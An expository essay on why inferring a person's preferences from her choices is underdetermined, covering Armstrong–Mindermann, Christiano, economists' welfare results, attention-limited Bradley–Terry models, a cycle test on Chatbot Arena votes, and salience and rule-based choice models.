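The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it remains wide open.

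Christiano argues that copying an expert is enough if the aim is to act as well as the expert. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay in the same series, Rohin Shah reserves the word "ambitious" for the further aim of learning a utility function that an AI system could pursue more capably than people can. To do better than a person, the system must depart from what she would do in some cases but not in others, so it needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

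Making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it in machine learning, doesn't separate a person's utility from her mistakes. Even a perfectly accurate model only allows a system to imitate her. Suppose a taster picks C over B 70 per cent of the time. One model gives C a utility 0.85 higher than B, with Bradley–Terry noise. Another gives B a utility 1 higher than C, and adds a bias of 1.85 towards C because of the menu's wording. Both put the log odds of choosing C at 0.85, and both can match her behaviour on every other menu. A helper would serve her C under the first model and B under the second.

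Christiano doubts that anyone could simply write down the right model of mistakes. He argues that people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that describing all the ways they depart from rationality may be as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Looking for whatever the brain is best at optimising would not help either, because the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by what they want.

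Christiano allows an exception for narrow tasks. A person driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a simple model of error is roughly right, so an observer can infer her goal. He does not expect this to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Economists' version of the problem

A decade before Armstrong and Mindermann, economists had found that choices don't reveal what is good for a person even if she never makes a mistake. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) let her happiness depend on the menu as well as on what she picks from it. Her choice then shows only that she is happier with that option than she would have been with the others on the same menu, not whether a different menu would have made her happier.

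Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with a person who always shares money when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the option. Asking her to choose whether to have the option does not settle which is true, because turning it down is itself a way of not sharing and would also make her feel guilty. They prove that for any record of choices, and any menu in it, there is a happiness function under which every choice is rational and that menu is the best one for her. This holds even when the record includes choices between menus, between sets of menus, and so on.

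Kőszegi and Rabin keep the planner perfectly rational and let the reward vary with the menu. The perfect maximiser in the taster's case works this way. She gets 1 for picking C over B and 0 for picking C over A, so her reward depends on the menu as well as the recipe she picks. In a companion article, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, they point out that every explanation involving mistakes has a fully rational counterpart that predicts the same choices. Depending on what else one assumes, this counterpart can lead to the same conclusions about the person's welfare or the opposite ones.

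Despite both results, Kőszegi and Rabin do not give up on inferring preferences. They think it is reasonable in most economic questions to assume that happiness does not depend on the menu, but they object that economists make this assumption without noticing that the choices don't support it.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is less hopeful. He argues that if unusual explanations of behaviour are allowed, many of them fit any pattern of choices, and he finds the restrictions that would narrow them down hard to justify. He adds that there may be no coherent objective to find. Someone who chooses by going down a checklist can behave exactly as if she maximised a utility function, without ever weighing the options against each other. A utility function inferred from her choices would predict them perfectly but would not describe anything she was trying to achieve.

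### What approximate rationality rules out

These arguments are strongest against an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, or only that the explanation is simple. An observer who assumes that the chooser is approximately rational has added a claim about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the observer cannot derive this claim from the choices, but the claim may still be true, and other conclusions may still follow from it.

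The minimiser is easy to exclude. It loses one unit of reward on every choice, when it could have lost none by picking the other option, so it isn't approximately rational in any of the usual senses. But the maximiser and the habit would pass even a test of full rationality. As Armstrong and Mindermann observe in a footnote, neither ever loses any reward, because the maximiser always gets the most it can and the habit has no reward to lose.

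Two further assumptions exclude both. If each recipe has the same utility on every menu, the taster can't get a reward merely for doing whatever she does. If no two recipes tie, she can't be indifferent to everything. If the observer adds these to the assumption that the better option wins each pair more than half the time, she can recover the order of the recipes from enough choices. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, give reasons to doubt that the better option wins that often, but no reason to doubt the inference.

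For the taster who is swayed by menus, the premise is false. The observer would rank the recipes A, C, B, when the true order is A, B, C. One might still call the taster approximately rational, since she picks the better recipe in two of the three pairs. If the observer assumes only that she gets at least two pairs right, three of the six possible orders fit her choices: A, C, B with no mistakes; A, B, C with a mistake between B and C; and C, A, B with a mistake between A and C.

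With more options, this weaker assumption excludes far more preference orders, but many remain. Ten recipes make 45 pairs. Suppose a taster's choices form a consistent ranking and the observer allows for consistent mistakes on up to four pairs. Then 649 of the 3.6 million possible orders remain. The reversed order would require mistakes on all 45 pairs, so the observer can be confident that the taster's true preferences aren't the opposite of her choices. But the recipe that beats all nine others could really be her fifth favourite.

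Christiano's argument allows a similar exception. Assuming that the taster's errors are random, and that she picks the better recipe more often than the worse one, is already a model of her mistakes, and it can be enough to improve on her choices. If she picks A over B 73 per cent of the time because of noise, a helper who always serves her A spares her the average loss of 0.27. But if her mistake is systematic, as it is between B and C, a helper who always serves the recipe she picks more often would serve her the wrong one every time.

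The dispute therefore depends on how far people's mistakes resemble noise. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong lists some that don't. People procrastinate although they would prefer to work, and some have prejudices they don't want and may not know about. Addicts may want to keep taking a drug they would never have wanted to start. Failing to notice a difference between two options can produce equally consistent errors. Noise may still describe most mistakes in choosing between recipes fairly well, but the choices alone cannot confirm this.

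### Assuming what counts as a mistake

People often agree about what someone else wants and about when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share some normative assumptions, which come neither from observation nor from a preference for simplicity. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. One example is the assumption that people usually choose the better option. Such assumptions are unavoidable in AI research. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that any method that learns a hidden reward from people's feedback assumes some model of their preferences, whether or not its designers say so.

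Adding a weak assumption to choice data can reveal a mistake. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes finding a person's mistakes in situations where it is obvious what she wants, then applying what one has learned to situations where it is less obvious. In one example, a person who has seen a fair coin land heads three times in a row prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If she had seen no flips, she would choose the second bet. If a dollar is worth the same to her whichever side comes up, she must believe that tails has become more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. If she cares only about her expected winnings, she must put the probability of tails above about 54 per cent.

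Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she chooses four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Someone who assumed that she understood coins would find this puzzling. But if she thinks tails is due, she has accepted one fewer fruit to get oranges in the case she considers more likely, so she likes oranges better than apples. We can infer this preference from her choice even though the choice doesn't improve her chance of getting oranges.

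She might simply enjoy betting on tails after heads, but Köszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it's contrived and doesn't carry over to other situations. Their argument relies partly on simplicity, but it works only because the assumption about money has already ruled out the degenerate explanations.

We can sometimes tell that a person has made a mistake without knowing which mistake it was. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, correctly says that she would choose this now, and then asks for anaesthetic during labour. If she underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. If she knew what she wanted but lacked the self-control to go through with it, her earlier choice is the better guide. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently.

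Another option is to let the person decide what counts as a mistake. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes treating an influence on someone's choices as a bias only if she agrees that it is one. The taster might say that she doesn't want menu descriptions to affect what she eats. In a similar experiment, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked subjects which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them make choices between lotteries that could violate those principles. Subjects could reconsider when their choices conflicted with the principles they had selected. Many wanted to follow the standard principles and revised their choices to fit them.

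This is good evidence, absent from the original choices, that some choices are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. But the endorsements are also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that they are more reliable than the choices they overrule. In a discussion of his essay, Shah makes the same point about a proposal to ask people how they want their lives to go. He says it assumes people can be mistaken about everything except that, which may be better than most models of error but could still be wrong. The subjects in the Allais study who changed their minds after hearing an argument are a reason for caution.

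Endorsed principles can also conflict. Armstrong gives the example of someone who doesn't want the other options on a menu to affect her ranking of two desserts, but takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. If the largest slice were gone, she would take a smaller one. She might stand by her choice and make an exception to the principle.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden) criticises the common practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then trying to reconstruct the true preferences behind them. Many economists continue the practice but make their judgements explicit. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) reports that economists increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. Those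 forces sometimes include preferences that the researcher judges irrelevant to welfare.

### Looking inside the chooser

The impossibility result concerns behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches her decisions might get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, whose hand only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he had that pair. Alice calls, which ends the hand.

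She may want the money and think from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but her call is rational for either one. We could tell them apart if we could read the procedure she follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it's below one half, she wants Bob to win.

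Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone has to decide which activity in a brain represents a belief and which represents a want, because a brain has no labels like the variable names in an invented program, such as "chance of winning". Evidence from inside the chooser therefore also needs interpretation, though the assumptions this requires may be easier to defend than a guess about her mistakes.

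### The comparison with physical laws

An optimist might reply that all scientists face this problem. No set of observations implies a law of physics, yet physicists find laws. Similarly, if people met a cooperative alien species with unfamiliar values and biases, they would surely come to understand what the aliens wanted after generations of study. Some method for doing this must then exist, and one could hope to make it precise, as mathematicians have done for the preference for simple theories.

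The comparison with physics works for predicting what the aliens will do. Rival physical theories usually predict different results for some possible experiment, and simplicity helps to choose among those that experimenters haven't yet separated. But the planner–reward pairs predict the same choices in every situation the aliens could face, and simplicity doesn't reliably separate them. Anyone who studied the aliens would also bring assumptions from her own case, for example that creatures tend to avoid what they want to avoid and that they know more about a decision after thinking about it longer. The optimist may be right that the study would succeed, but it would succeed because of those assumptions, so the method would have to include them.

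Physicists also get more feedback. If a physicist's theory is wrong, some measurement will eventually differ from its predictions. But if the taster picks recipe C because its menu description sways her, an observer who thinks she loves the recipe may go on predicting her choices correctly forever.

### Asking for less than a utility function

An observer who only wants to predict the taster's choices, or to order exactly what she would have ordered, does not need her complete utility function and can ignore the difference between her wants and her mistakes.

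In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest a way to judge what is better for a person without asking what she is trying to achieve. Roughly, they count option x as better than y if she never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, so it can serve as a standard of welfare. They also show that no other standard ranks more options without sometimes overruling her choices.

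However, their standard leaves some options unranked and counts any mistake that the person makes every time as a preference. It puts C above B for the taster who is swayed by menus, because she never picks B when C is available. Applied literally to someone who picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, it does not rank A and B, because she sometimes picks each. To say that A is better for her, the observer has to treat the other 27 per cent of her choices as errors.

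## Relevance: which differences the chooser notices

A taster who picks each of two recipes half the time may like them equally, or she may have a clear favourite that she can't identify from a spoonful. For example, one dish may be much better the next day, but she tastes both fresh. This is a relevance effect, a distortion that arises because the chooser notices or weighs only some of the differences that matter to her hidden utility.

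In the Bradley–Terry model, an even split always means that two options are equally good. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives health insurance as a case where this inference can fail. Plans differ in their monthly cost, the doctors they include and the services they cover, so a person may choose almost at random even though one plan is much better for her. The loss from such mistakes can be much larger than one would estimate from the choice frequencies.

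Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model that allows for both possibilities:

log odds of A over B = default + attention × (u(A) − u(B))

Here u is the utility the person would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier is zero or positive and can differ from pair to pair. The default is a bias towards one option, regardless of how good that option is, such as a habit of picking whatever is on the left. If every default is zero and the attention multiplier is the same for every pair, the model is the Bradley–Terry model, with the attention multiplier in place of β.

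If the default is zero, a utility gap of 0.1 with attention of 1 gives log odds of 0.1, so the chooser picks the better option 52.5 per cent of the time. A gap of 10 with attention of 0.01 gives the same result.

### Where the attention multiplier comes from

Xing takes the form of this equation from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of learning more about the options. The chooser picks the strategy that maximises

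expected utility − κ × information

The information term measures how much her choice depends on the facts, and is zero if she would choose the same way whatever they were. Each unit of information subtracts κ from her utility. Under the best strategy, the log odds that she picks the first option, given the actual facts, equal a constant plus 1/κ times the utility difference. Attention is therefore high when κ is small. The constant depends on how often she picks each option across all the situations she thought possible. If she picks the first option three quarters of the time overall, the constant is log 3, or about 1.1.

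Xing says that this theory motivates the model but doesn't prove it. The equation describes choices in one state of the facts, and averaging over several states generally gives choice frequencies of a different form. The equation also fails if the chooser already knows the utility gap, because she then has nothing to learn and takes the better option. Xing's model is therefore a simplified description, whose default also covers the effects of order, layout and eye-catching details. It has one attention number per pair, so it doesn't record which differences the chooser missed.

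*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes that, for a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare the more similar they are. In its model of choices between lotteries, the comparison is easiest when one lottery gives at least as good a chance as the other of winning a prize of any given size or larger.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

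Xing gives an example in which options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The better option is chosen more often than not in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. The log odds for A over B, A over C and B over C are in the ratio 1:1:5 (0.4, 0.4 and 2 in the table), and all the defaults are zero.

| Choice | Utility difference | Attention | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
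| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |

B and C might be two versions of the same soup, one of them obviously too salty, while A is a curry that is hard to compare with either.

If the observer asks about each pair equally often, A wins an average of 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 times per round of three choices, and B wins 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 times. The best Bradley–Terry fit has to match these totals, so with C's score set to zero, it gives B a higher score (1.11) than A (0.98).

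| Choice | True probability | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.75 |

B gets a higher fitted utility than A because the chooser notices B's advantage over C more easily than A's larger one. The fitted gap between A and C is slightly smaller than the gap between B and C, when it should be twice as large.

When the log odds are small, one can work out the fit by hand. Xing proves that it then approaches the scores whose differences come closest to the log odds by least squares, with each pair weighted by how often the observer asks about it. For log odds of 1, 1 and 5 and equal weights, the scores a and b (with C at zero) minimise

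(a − b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4, so a = 8/3 and b = 10/3.

The weights can change the ranking as well as the gaps. If the observer in the example asks about A and B twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the fit puts A ahead of B by 0.09.

The correct order, A, B, C, can still be recovered from the data. An observer can get it by looking only at which option wins each pair, or by using Chambers and colleagues' method of finding the order that contradicts the fewest choices. A, B, C contradicts 31 per cent of them, and B, A, C contradicts 37 per cent. The reversal happens because the Bradley–Terry model puts all three comparisons on one scale, even though the chooser's attention differs between them.

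*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a model by He and Natenzon that limits how freely attention can vary. The choice probability depends on the utility difference divided by a distance between the options, so the inverse of the distance acts as Xing's attention multiplier. The direct distance from A to C can't be longer than the distance by way of B. Xing's example breaks this rule, because its distances are 2.5 from A to B, 0.5 from B to C and 5 from A to C. But a slightly changed example obeys it. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 9, 1 and 0, and the log odds of choosing A over B, A over C and B over C are in the ratio 1 to 1.1 to 5. If the log odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit still puts B first.

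### The cycle test

An observer doesn't know the true utilities, but she can check whether any single set of scores fits the log odds. Xing's test is to go round a closed loop of options and add up the log odds of each option over the next. If scores exist that fit every pair exactly, the sum is zero for every loop. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives

0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2

The last term is negative because it is the log odds of C over A. So no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these choice probabilities.

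If the scores exist, the sum around a loop of three options is (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), which is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, the observer can give one option a score of zero and find the score of any other by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons between them. Any two chains must give the same answer, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop. Pukdee and colleagues express the same condition with ratios of positive numbers instead of logarithms.

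Checking loops of three options is enough if the observer has asked about every pair, but it may not be if some pairs are missing. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which every triangle of compared options is consistent but a loop of six is not. With real data, the observer also has to allow for sampling noise. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether a set of comparisons fits the model, and finds that testing is possible under conditions similar to those needed for estimating the scores.

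Choices can fail the cycle test even when the majority preferences are transitive. In Xing's example, the majority of choices favor A over B, B over C, and A over C. These choices satisfy a weaker condition called weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A beats C at least half the time. Bradley–Terry implies this condition, and so does Xing's model if there are no defaults and attention is never zero.

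Researchers usually test for weak stochastic transitivity by assuming that it holds and looking for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no such evidence is not a reason to believe that transitivity holds, since there may be too little data. Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity fails and looks for evidence that it holds. For the probabilities in Xing's example, the test would need about 110 choices on each pair to confirm transitivity at the 5 per cent level, if the observed shares matched those probabilities.

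### Why choice frequencies do not separate utility, attention and defaults

Passing or failing the cycle test does not reveal the hidden utility. Xing proves that an observer who knows every choice probability exactly still can't work out utilities, attention and defaults from them. The proof takes one line. Choose any utilities and any attention multipliers, and set the default for each pair to whatever is left over:

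default = log odds − attention × (u(A) − u(B))

The model then reproduces every choice probability. Every explanation in the table gives the example's log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2. The attention and default columns list the values for A–B, A–C and B–C in that order.

| Utilities of A, B, C | Attention | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 0.004, 0.004, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
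| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4, 2.4, 3 |
| Any | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 2 |

In the third row, C is the best option, but strong defaults pull the chooser away from it. The last row is the fixed habit from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Xing proves a version of their result for a much narrower family of models, so restricting the chooser to a plausible-looking formula isn't enough to avoid the problem.

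Ruling out defaults lets the observer recover the order A, B, C from the example, but not the gaps, as the first two rows show. Without defaults, the attention for each pair must equal the log odds divided by the utility difference, and since attention can't be negative, an option that wins a majority must have the higher utility. She could recover about as much by assuming only that the better option wins more than half the time. The exception is a pair that splits exactly evenly. If attention to it may be zero, either option could be better by any amount.

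Xing concludes that a larger model or more choices of the same kind would not solve the problem. A Bayesian prior alone would not solve it either, because the choices would never change the observer's relative confidence in any two rows of the table.

Attention also affects how much an observer can learn from each choice when defaults are absent and she knows the multiplier. Xing shows that the information in a choice about the size of the utility gap is proportional to the square of attention. Pairs that split nearly evenly are the most informative under Bradley–Terry, but they reveal little about the gap if the split is even because attention is close to zero, since the answers are then nearly random.

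Suppose the observer knows the size of the gap and wants to identify the better option with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing's lower bound is 2 choices for B against C and 21 for A against C, although the gap between A and C is twice as large. If attention to A and C were a tenth as great, the bound would be about 2,000. Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore be less useful than getting the chooser to look more carefully once.

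Some researchers restrict the multiplier. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models the rater's rationality as a scale factor that depends on observed variables through a formula with a fixed number of unknowns. The factor can be negative, meaning the rater tends to pick the worse answer. Xing suggests recording response times, which provide information about the size of the gap that the choices don't.

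### Distortions that the cycle test cannot detect

Limited attention is harmless if it is the same for every pair and there are no defaults. Halving the attention on every pair halves all the fitted utility gaps, but the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so the only effect is that the observer learns more slowly.

A steady liking for a particular format is more troublesome. Suppose the hidden utilities of recipes A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and attention is 1 for every pair, but the menu prints C in an attractive style that adds 1.5 to its log odds against any other recipe. The log odds are then 1 for A over B, 0.5 for A over C and 0.5 for C over B. The log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the choices pass the cycle test. Bradley–Terry fits them perfectly with scores of 2, 1 and 1.5, and wrongly ranks C above B.

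As an example of this, Xing mentions that people rating chatbots may prefer familiar formats or concise answers. The default for each pair is then the difference between two bonuses, one for each answer's format, and the bonuses become part of the fitted scores. The ranking of two answers is wrong whenever the difference in bonuses favours the worse answer and is larger than the utility difference multiplied by attention. But if the person likes concise answers for their own sake, the bonus belongs in her hidden utility and the fitted scores are correct. Her choices are the same whether the bonus is a distortion or part of her utility.

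The test can also miss unequal attention by coincidence. This happens with the chooser whose impressions compress high utilities, so that utilities of 100, 1 and 0 look like 2, 1 and 0. In Xing's terms, she gives much less attention to the pairs involving A.

### Votes on chatbots

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The data set has 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which make up 31 per cent, kept the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and took the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

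To measure how badly the log odds fail the test, Xing splits them into the part that the best set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic share is the sum of squares of the remainder divided by that of the log odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. In the three-option example, with log odds of 1, 1 and 5, the remainder has size 5/3 on each pair. The cyclic share is 3 × (5/3)² divided by 1² + 1² + 5², or 31 per cent.

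In the Arena votes, the cyclic share was 4.2 per cent. Chance would produce some cycles even if voters followed Bradley–Terry exactly, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 data sets of the same size. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent, and a share as large as the real one was rare (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result. It is therefore unlikely that any single score per model generated these votes.

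The result depends somewhat on how the data are treated. It holds with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side raises p to 0.06, and also including pairs with few votes makes the result no longer significant. Xing suggests that the ties dilute the signal, which is plausible, but voters who can't see a difference would also be expected to choose a tie, so there is a case for keeping the ties.

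The misfit is also small. Using the best scores instead of the observed frequencies lowers predictive accuracy by 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. A fair coin toss, for comparison, contains 1 bit. No single loop of three models stood out. Xing does not claim that the order of the models is wrong, and a cyclic share this far below the example's 31 per cent gives little reason to expect a reversal near the top of the table.

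The votes also do not show that attention is responsible, because they pool many voters and many prompts. One model may be better at writing code and another at writing poems, and averaging over the two kinds of prompt can produce a cyclic remainder even if every voter follows Bradley–Terry on each prompt. Si finds that in two earlier experiments, on snack foods and on the similarity of images, differences between people were enough to explain patterns that look like difficulty in comparing options. Better evidence of difficulty would be a pattern in which A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time and A beats C only 60 per cent of the time. Si shows that no mixture of people whose choices depend only on utility gaps could produce this pattern.

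### When only the salient features count

Xing's model does not specify what the chooser fails to notice. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two options only on the features that differ most. Each feature has a weight, and the log odds of choosing one option over the other are the weighted sum of the differences on those salient features. The person's true ranking depends on all the features.

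Suppose a taster cares equally about flavour, cheapness and ease of preparation, and each has a weight of 1.

| Recipe | Flavour | Cheapness | Ease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The totals are the earlier utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with 6 added to each. Now suppose the taster compares each pair only on the feature with the largest difference. Between A and B that is flavour, where B leads by 3. Between A and C it is ease, where A leads by 4, and between B and C it is cheapness, where C leads by 3. So she chooses B over A, A over C and C over B, each at least 95 per cent of the time. Her utilities give a consistent ranking, but her majority choices form a cycle, and two of the three contradict that ranking.

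A Bradley–Terry fit to one score per recipe puts A, B and C in the right order but only about 0.04 apart, so it predicts nearly even splits for choices that are almost certain. But an observer who knows the features and the salience rule can recover the weights, and from them the totals. The log odds of 3 for B over A come from a flavour difference of 3, so flavour has a weight of 1. The other two pairs give the weights of ease and cheapness in the same way.

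Bower and Balzano represent each pair as a list of the differences between its two options, with zeros for the features that the chooser ignores. They prove that an observer can identify the chooser's weights if and only if these lists together span the whole space of features. She can't learn the weight of a feature that is never salient or never varies. In simulations where choosers used one feature out of ten, the error of Bower and Balzano's estimates shrank as comparisons accumulated, while the error of the usual model, which assumes that people use all the features, stopped shrinking.

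All of this requires the observer to know the features and the salience rule in advance. If she could choose a different set of salient features for each pair after seeing the choices, the model would be much less constrained. Bower and Balzano leave learning the rule from the data to future work, though they choose the number of salient features by checking which number predicts best.

Bower and Balzano tested the model on data that Kaufman and colleagues had collected by asking people which of two US legislative districts was more compact. In one set of three districts, everyone picked A over B and 67 per cent picked B over C, but only 70 per cent picked A over C. If choices depended on gaps along a single scale, people would pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B. Bower and Balzano suggest that A's outline differs from the other two in an obvious way, while B and C look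 so similar that people have to consider all their features.

Of the 48 triples of districts that could be checked, 17 broke the rule that the widest gap should produce the most lopsided vote. The majorities were transitive in all 48, but transitive majorities can still be wrong. Twenty pairs also appeared in a separate task where people ranked several districts at once, and in four of them the district that usually won the pairwise comparison usually ranked lower. Sampling noise may explain some of these cases.

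Bower and Balzano trained their model on 5,150 comparisons of 94 different pairs, then measured how closely its ranking agreed with people's full rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Their model did better than a Bradley–Terry model that used all the features on six of seven test sets. Its average tau was 0.48 on one of these sets, compared with 0.20 for Bradley–Terry, and 0.42 on another, compared with 0.06. On the seventh set, its average was 0.14, compared with 0.20 for Bradley–Terry.

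The model did no better on a second data set, in which people said which of two shoes was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. Both models correctly predicted 73 to 80 per cent of the easy comparisons and 56 to 60 per cent of the hard ones. This may be because the question already named the feature to look at. Neither data set concerns what people want for themselves, so this evidence for salience is more about perception and judgement than about utility.

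### When people follow simple rules

People may also ignore information in the same way in every comparison. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) models choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people had said that they only considered whether a patient had dependents, not how many. In the model, the decider first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". She then adds up the edited values for each patient, and the difference between the totals determines the choice probability, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula. How she edits one feature can depend on another feature of the same patient.

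Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms. One is that the probabilities of choosing X over Y and Y over Z determine the probability of choosing X over Z. This axiom and two further conditions imply that each patient has a single score. When the final stage uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's choice probabilities therefore pass the cycle test, unlike those in Xing's example. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real people sometimes violate the axioms, so the model may describe an idealised version of how someone decides.

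They fitted a separate model to each person in two earlier studies (15 and 40 participants) and to five simulated deciders that followed rules from the interviews. The table gives the average share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
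| Bradley–Terry | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For the real participants, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and uses no thresholds. That difference is well within the variation between people, so predictive accuracy gives little reason to think they followed two-stage rules. The advantage was clearer for the simulated deciders, which did follow such rules.

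The main benefit is a more detailed description of how someone decides. In the two-stage model of one participant, P4, a patient having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and the years of life the patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78 per cent of P4's choices, compared with 76 per cent for logistic regression and 70 per cent for a decision tree. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to check whether people can understand such descriptions.

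One simulated decider gives a point to each patient with dependents, a point to each who has waited more than six years, and a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, however small the difference. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds in the first two rules but can't represent the third. If three otherwise identical patients would gain 20, 10 and 5 years, the decider has an 84 per cent chance of choosing the one who would gain more, whichever two are compared. No single score per option can reproduce these equal rates, just as none could for the constant-error chooser.

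Even when the model fits perfectly, the observer has to decide whether a rule expresses what the person values or only saves effort. In a preprint of the same paper, Cousins and colleagues (2025) say that some rules should not be copied, such as shortcuts people take when tired and biases from how a question is framed. They suggest using the model to find these rules and replacing them with ones the user specifies. P4 may believe that one dependent matters nearly as much as three, or may never have compared the numbers. Either would produce the same choices and fitted scores.

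## Redundancy among options: near copies

Even when a chooser notices every difference that matters to her, an observer can misread her choices if some of her options are nearly the same. For example, a menu may list two versions of one soup, and a chatbot can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. A redundancy effect is the distortion that arises when the observer treats such overlapping options as separate.

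### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard example is an objection to the axiom from which Luce derived his formula. Economists call the axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. For any options x and y, the odds between them must be the same on any two menus S and T that contain both:

P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T)

Luce's formula satisfies the axiom because it gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βu), so the ratio of two options' probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both.

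The economist Gerard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and people usually retell his objection as a story about buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, so the car and the bus have equal fitted utilities. Then the company adds a blue bus on the same route. She doesn't care about the colour, so the blue bus has the same utility as the red one. Luce's formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The car's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing has changed in the choice between driving and taking a bus. The car should keep its half, and the buses should get a quarter each. With nine colours of bus, the formula implies that she drives 10 per cent of the time.

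The error comes from treating the disturbances as independent. In the random utility version of Luce's formula, each bus gets its own random disturbance, so a second bus gives bus travel another chance to have the highest utility. With β at 1, two identical buses are together chosen as often as one bus with log 2, or about 0.69, more utility. But if the commuter wavers because she feels like driving on some days and not others, both buses share the same disturbance, and adding the second doesn't make her more likely to take a bus.

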